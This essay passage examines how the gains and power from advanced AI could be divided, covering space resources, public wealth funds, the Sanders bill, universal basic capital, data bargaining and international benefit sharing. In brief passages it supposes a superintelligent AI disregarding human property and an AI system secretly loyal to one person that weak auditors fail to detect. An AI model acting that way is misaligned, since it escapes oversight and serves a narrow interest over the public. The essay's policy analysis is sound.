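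These bargains include only people who have something to bargain with. If a few people hold all the power, fewer values are represented, which is why MacAskill and Moorhouse count concentrated power among the main obstacles to a good future. Rich parties can also bargain by making threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could extort resources from someone who does by threatening to mistreat a great many of them. If people spent only 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, and the resulting harms counted 100 times as much as goods, those harms would outweigh everything good the other 99% produced.

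### Who gets the resources in space

Growth on this scale would depend largely on resources beyond the Earth. The Sun has 99.8% of the Solar System's mass. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that a country in control of the Sun's energy would have little to fear from the economies still on Earth, though it might lose to a much more intelligent AI on Earth.

Nobody owns these resources yet, so a country could take them without attacking anyone. *How to make the future better* warns that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent this way. This is a problem for Drexler, who expects greed to provoke resistance. If a country takes nothing that others now have, they may put up little resistance until it is too strong to stop.

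International law has long described space as "the province of all mankind". But according to Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026), a long American campaign of deregulation allowed one company, SpaceX, to dominate orbit. When SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, its head, Elon Musk, became the first dollar trillionaire.

The AI Futures Project presents its scenario *AI 2040* as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In the epilogue, people receive claims on space that they may sell, so those who were already rich can buy up other people's galaxies. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* compares this to Russia after the Soviet collapse, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a few people controlled the companies.

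The reply proposes banning the sale of these claims, as many countries ban the sale of organs. This would prevent some trades that both sides want, but it would protect people's shares and not just their incomes. Another option is to distribute only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and let later generations decide who gets each shell of space beyond that.

It also argues, contrary to Drexler, that if people expect to keep for ever whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives, they have a reason to grab as much as possible first, by taking reckless risks or opposing safety measures that would delay their gains. The prospect of abundance would then cause conflict instead of preventing it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether people expect a negotiated division or a race, and the anxious readers Alexander was addressing seem to expect a race.

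Claims to galaxies also raise Mowshowitz's question of who would enforce them. In *on owning galaxies* (2026), Simon Lermen doubts that a superintelligent AI would respect human property any more than the Spanish respected the Aztecs' gold. Alexander replied in the comments that if AI systems keep following instructions to serve their users and obey the law, existing property might survive because nobody would have time to replace it. In that case, whoever can change those instructions has a power that owning galaxies does not provide.

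### Competition between values

Even a fair division might not last. Suppose two groups are racing to settle the universe, and each can burn up a galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1% sooner. If both want galaxies for people to live in, they can both gain by agreeing to go slower. But a group that wants only to expand has no reason to agree. It will burn up each galaxy to reach the next one first, and a group that wants to use its resources must either fall behind or give up what it wanted them for.

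Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) calls such values "locust" values. It isn't clear that anyone would hold them, or that burning resources would bring much extra speed. But milder versions of the problem are easier to imagine. A group that refuses to deceive or exploit others, or that has to protect fragile human bodies, may be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. Drexler's argument doesn't solve this problem, because it relies on each side preferring a safe and ample share to a risky attempt at more.

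The obvious solution is to stop the most aggressive competitors, but this requires someone strong enough to do it. Neighbouring galaxies might learn of a conquest millions of years later, too late to punish it. Forethought therefore proposes that every ship leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligent AI, the "nightwatchman", which would always remain stronger than anyone in the colony the ship founded. It would prevent settlers from seizing others' resources, endangering the universe or causing suffering on a vast scale, and would otherwise let them govern themselves.

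Under this plan, settlers could own whole star systems without having the final say over what happened in them. The proposal acknowledges that a bad set of rules could become permanent, and that a flaw shared by all the nightwatchmen would put every colony at risk. Its authors would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the system would enforce only its narrow rules.

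## What proposals for sharing AI's gains would share

The settlers in that plan would own star systems that they didn't fully control. Ownership and control are often separate on Earth too. A pensioner may live on the profits of companies without having any say in how they are run. Proposals for sharing the gains from AI can therefore spread income, ownership or control, and spreading one may not spread the others.

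In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) arrange the main proposals by how much control they would give citizens over capital in a world where AI and robots can do all the work. They leave aside how governments would raise the money and how much they would hand out, which makes it easier to compare proposals that cost the same.

### Payments

Philanthropy gives citizens the least control, because the robots' owners keep everything they don't give away. The giving could last if the owners valued each other's cooperation and each insisted that the others keep giving. But they could renegotiate at any time without asking the recipients, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

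With a universal basic income, citizens influence capital only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate companies. The same is largely true of universal basic services, where the government provides things like housing and food instead of cash. A legislature could end either scheme. People could then vote, protest or perhaps sue, but they would own nothing that produced an income. Workers can stop working if their employer stops paying them, but people who live on a basic income have nothing to withhold.

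Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic. Almost every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour employers don't value much, including many disabled and elderly people. Rich people keep paying taxes because any who evaded them would face punishment by courts that the others' taxes fund.

This is good evidence that recipients don't have to be productive. But pensioners have working children, and most workers expect to become pensioners, so people who still have leverage have reasons to defend these payments. No country has tested whether the payments would last if hardly anyone worked.

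People could also use a basic income to buy shares, but Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for a government to make that choice for them. People used to living on wages may save too little. A large fund may invest more cheaply and in a wider range of companies. Widespread control of capital may also protect people other than the owners.

Suppose a share with a vote costs its owner 10 a year more than one without, and each additional citizen who holds a vote makes a takeover of the economy slightly less likely. If that reduction in risk is worth 0.0001 to each of ten million citizens, each additional voter creates a total benefit of 1,000. But the buyer pays 10 and receives only 0.0001, so nobody buys the vote, although everyone would be better off if they all did.

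### A fund with five directors

A sovereign wealth fund holds state-owned assets such as shares. Alaska's pays dividends to residents, while Norway's helps pay for public services. The state can vote as a shareholder and keeps receiving dividends even if a company moves abroad.

Suppose a country of ten million citizens has a fund that owns all the stock in its AI companies. The companies pay the fund 100 billion a year, and the fund gives each citizen 10,000. A five-member board decides by majority how to vote all the stock. Board members receive 10,000 each, like everyone else, so income from AI is equal.

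Citizens share the companies' profits, but only the five directors control the companies, by majority vote. A director's vote decides the outcome when the other four split two against two. If those four vote at random, this happens in 6 of 16 cases, so each director has a Banzhaf score of 3/8. Everyone else has a score of zero. If the companies' profits double, each citizen's dividend rises to 20,000, but the scores stay the same. Three directors could also halve the dividend to build more data centres, or order the companies to stop serving a city whose residents had protested.

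How worrying this is depends largely on who chooses the directors. Citizens who elect the directors every two years can vote out a board that cuts the dividend. But if a president appoints the directors for life, the president or the directors gain the control that shareholders used to have.

If all citizens voted on every company decision, they would have equal control, but a single vote would so rarely change the result that few people would study the questions carefully. An elected board may therefore give citizens more control as a group, even though they would not vote directly on what the companies do.

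### Half of the AI companies

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill resembling this example. It would place half the stock of the largest American AI companies in a public fund. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create \$7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund's value each year would give everyone in America more than \$1,000.

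American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains how the transfer would work. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones and give them to the Treasury. If its founder held 60 of the original shares, the founder's share of both profits and votes would fall from 60% to 30%. If the new shares carried no votes, the public would receive the same dividends, but the founder would keep 60% of the votes.

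Sanders wants the shareholder votes as well as the money. A seven-member commission would cast them. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. With half the votes, the commission could block any shareholder decision that needed a majority. If the commission decided by majority, four members could block such decisions at every company the bill covered.

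A government can also take control without sharing income. American Action Forum mentions the "golden share" that the Trump administration obtained in U.S. Steel. A golden share gives its holder special powers, such as a veto, but not necessarily a large share of the profits.

Public stakes have support beyond Sanders. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes President Trump calling a partnership with the public "a beautiful thing". OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund for every citizen. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* supports the fund as a way to broaden ownership and narrow the economic gap. Whether such a fund would also narrow the gap in power depends on who votes its shares.

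Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the Sanders bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The Congressional Research Service warned that the bill could also face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026).

### Shares that people hold themselves

With universal basic capital, the government gives citizens shares, which protect them in a way that a basic income doesn't. A company normally pays the same dividend on every share of the same kind, so it can't stop paying small shareholders without also stopping payments to rich ones, who can afford good lawyers. But the state could still confiscate the shares, and those who control the company could keep its profits inside it instead of paying dividends, which shareholders without votes could do little to prevent.

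Even voting shares may not give citizens much control. Suppose a founder owns 20% of a company and millions of citizens own the other 80%. If only a tenth of the citizens vote, they cast 8% against the founder's 20%, and the founder wins with 71% of the votes cast. A public fund that voted the whole 80% together would win. This is one reason Trammell and Ho don't treat control as a single scale, since a democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say than shares of their own.

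Letting citizens sell their shares could also concentrate control. A single vote almost never decides anything, so a buyer has to pay a citizen little more than the dividends are worth. Once someone has bought 51% of the shares, they can always outvote everyone who refused to sell. Many Russians sold their shares after the Soviet collapse, and control became concentrated in a similar way.

Banning sales would prevent this, but it would also stop people from selling when they urgently need money for medical treatment. A government could instead let people sell a few years' dividends but not their votes. It might also restrict borrowing against future payments, as the United States does with Social Security.

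The most extreme option Trammell and Ho consider is giving each citizen some machines with a "kill switch" that lets the owner shut them down or even destroy them. They admit that this may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed scheme would be immensely dangerous. They use the example to show what direct control over capital would mean. People could switch off their machines, as workers now withhold their labour.

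That comparison works only if other people need the machines. In the earlier example with capital at 10,000, suppose citizens own 30% of it and switch off their share. Output falls by about 29%, and the citizens lose their income from those machines, but the owners of the other 70% lose nothing because their machines run just as well without the citizens' machines. A switch on a power station or a chip factory would give citizens far more leverage, but an angry owner or a thief who stole the switch could also do far more harm.

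| Proposal | What it spreads | Who could end it | What recipients could do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Income | The donors | Appeal to the donors |
| Basic income or services | Income | The legislature | Vote, protest or sue |
| Public fund | Income, and some control if citizens choose the board | The board or the legislature | Replace the board, if they elect it |
| Own shares without votes | Income and ownership | Those who control the company, or the state | Sue, or sell if the law allows it |
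| Own shares with votes | Income, ownership and some control | A majority of the votes, or the state | Organise to outvote the managers |
| Own machines with switches | Income, ownership and direct control | Anyone able to disable the switches | Stop machines that others need |

### Bargaining over data

Other proposals try to give people leverage before there is money to share. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want journalists, researchers, artists and other producers of information to negotiate jointly with the companies that use their work to train AI. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of the value goes to whoever is large enough to exploit it. They fear that, at the extreme, this could lead to a "capital singularity", in which one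 or very few actors hold nearly all financial, informational and market power.

Suppose an AI company would lose 100 million without the archives of 1,000 local newspapers, but once it has 999 of them, the last adds only 10,000. A newspaper that bargains alone can't ask for much more than 10,000, so all 1,000 bargaining separately can ask for about 10 million in total. If they can withhold all their archives together, they can ask for up to 100 million.

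Besides payment, they could negotiate limits on how companies use the data and requirements to report that use, as Vincent and colleagues suggest. For instance, journalists might refuse to let anyone use their archives to build surveillance software. Governments would first have to clarify competition law, because sellers who agree on a price can look like a cartel.

The leverage lasts only as long as companies need new data from people. A newspaper can't withhold an archive that a company has already copied, and AI systems may increasingly learn from what other AI systems produce. Vincent and colleagues expect human information to remain valuable because of its variety. If they are wrong, producers would do better to bargain now for rights that last, such as ownership or votes, than for a yearly fee that a company can later stop paying.

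### Dividing authority and widening access

80,000 Hours lists several ways to spread power over AI itself. Contracts between governments and AI companies could prevent either side from gaining too much influence, and several democracies could host data centres. Companies could share their best systems widely when this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted groups, such as legislators and auditors.

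Access matters for oversight as well as for everyday use. If an AI system is secretly loyal to one person, auditors with much weaker systems may never notice. But a company can usually withdraw access at any time, so legislators who depend on its system to investigate that company need a legal right to keep using it.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and enterprises. To count as an actor, a system must make important decisions with little human involvement, but it need not be conscious. They want each of the four actors to check the others, along the lines of separated powers and federalism. Describing power this way could help lawmakers notice decisions that no particular person made. It could also give companies an excuse to blame their systems,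 so the law would still need to identify which people must answer for each system.

One objection is that dividing authority slows decisions. Suppose a military AI system needs approval from a minister, a judge and a legislative committee, and each independently approves half of all proposals. If all three must agree, one proposal in eight passes, but if any two are enough, half pass, the same share as with one person deciding alone, and no single person can launch an attack. Consulting three parties still takes time, but a law could let the minister order a purely defensive response at once and require a second approval within hours.

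Another objection is that spreading control makes AI less safe. 80,000 Hours grants that a sole developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety, and that fewer people could misuse AI to make biological weapons. But the prospect of becoming the sole developer could make developers race more recklessly to get there. Some measures reduce both the risk of concentrated power and the risk of unsafe AI. An audit for hidden goals, for example, can reveal a system that secretly serves a would-be dictator or one that pursues goals nobody intended.

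### Benefits and decisions between countries

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three things that leading countries and companies could share with others: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. They add "sharing governance", meaning giving developing countries a voice in international AI agreements. Most have very little now. Of seven major recent agreements and initiatives on AI governance outside the United Nations, members of the G7 group of rich democracies had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none.

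Money is the most flexible of these benefits, but donors can easily stop giving it. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations' target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit in advance to donating much of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI similarly capped its investors' returns and assigned the excess to a nonprofit. Dennis and colleagues cite reports that the company later planned to drop the cap to attract investors.

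Sharing access can create dependence. Suppose a country's hospitals and tax office come to rely on foreign AI, so that losing it would cut the country's output by 20%, while the supplier's country would lose perhaps 0.1% of its own. Baldwin's trading partners gained power over each other because both would suffer if trade stopped, but here the supplier's side has nearly all the power. Dennis and colleagues warn that the supplier could threaten to cut off access unless the other country adopted certain policies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks what recourse there would be if a party with sole control of AI development broke its agreements. Other countries would probably have very little, unless they had something that party needed.

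Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, want poorer countries to look for bargaining power. India, for example, could use its market, which is the largest open to the big technology companies and was OpenAI's second largest. They fear that without bargaining power, benefit sharing will strengthen the United States and China, because other countries will choose one of the two as a supplier. They point to global health, where poorer countries have contributed genetic resources to research on pandemic products but usually have not received the benefits.

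In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. They treat a say in how it is governed as a separate right, though one they think people probably have too. They concede that their argument from human rights weakens once people's basic needs are met, so it could justify sending medicine to a poor country but not giving that country an equal share of AI profits.

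One of their examples shows how a country can share benefits without creating dependence. In 1959, an engineer at Volvo invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the design for free. Those manufacturers gained no say over Volvo, but Volvo couldn't threaten to take their seat belts away. Similarly, people can keep an AI model they have downloaded, whereas a company can cut off access to a model that runs on its servers. But the permanence that protects users is dangerous if the model turns out to be harmful, because nobody can recall it.

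*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) adds that the country where an AI company has its headquarters may not have the only legitimate claim to the profits, since workers, data and natural resources from many countries help to create them. It mentions treaties and internationally governed funds among the possible responses. Such a fund would have the same problem as the fund with five directors, because it could pay every country fairly while a few large members cast all its votes.

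### The powerful redistributor

A state strong enough to redistribute nearly everything is a concentration of power. Someone who gets 90% of their income from a job and 10% from the state risks losing the 10% by angering the government, while someone who gets all of it from the state risks losing all of it. And a government that can take half the stock of any AI company can threaten to do so if the company supports its opponents.

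American Action Forum raises a version of this objection to the Sanders bill. The commission's representatives on company boards would have to pursue its goals even when this hurt the company financially, and shareholders couldn't hold them liable. Other directors might give in out of fear of the government. American law generally prevents one person from serving on the boards of two competitors, but under the bill, representatives with the same instructions would sit on the boards of rival companies. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating how the companies compete, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this.

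Governments can also gain this kind of power without owning companies, as with export controls. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that centralised control of computing power carries a major risk of authoritarian rule.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend public stakes in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* and think critics overlook their "civic dividends". Leaving the stock where it is would keep its present owners in control, so the fact that a public fund has power doesn't settle whether public or private control is worse. Voters can at least remove a government, a power most people don't have over the head of a company.

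Good design could also reduce the danger. Ten independent funds with 5% each would pay the same dividends as one fund with 50%, but anyone who took control of one of them would gain only 5% of the votes. If citizens were given shares directly, the government wouldn't decide every year who received what. The government would still need great power to make the original transfer, and a later government might use that power to take the shares back. Independent courts would therefore matter at least as much as the choice between a fund and individual shares.

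### Removing power without handing it to someone else

If power were strictly zero-sum, any power a reform took from AI companies would go to someone else, and the only question would be who should have it. If total power can grow, a government can also limit what anyone may do to others, which may let people do more together.

Suppose 1,000 farms rely on one company's AI. The farmers could spend 60 million on a shared irrigation system that would earn them 100 million. But once the system was running, the company could threaten to switch off their AI unless they paid 90 million. The farmers would lose 50 million overall, so they don't build it. Now suppose a law lets customers keep a working copy of any AI system they have paid for. The threat no longer works, so the farmers build the irrigation system and gain 40 million.

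The company has lost its power over the farmers, but no official or board has acquired it. The company is no poorer, because it could never have collected 90 million from a system that nobody built. The farmers can now do something together that they couldn't do before. Courts have to enforce the law, but they don't have to run the company or decide what each farmer receives.

This counts in favour of proposals that make it harder for anyone to threaten others, such as payments that courts will enforce, several competing suppliers, and AI systems that people can keep using if a supplier withdraws.

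This solution doesn't work for some decisions. Somebody has to command the army and decide when an AI system is too dangerous to release, so a law can't simply abolish those powers. Societies still have to choose who holds them, how many others must agree to a decision, and who can remove the holder.
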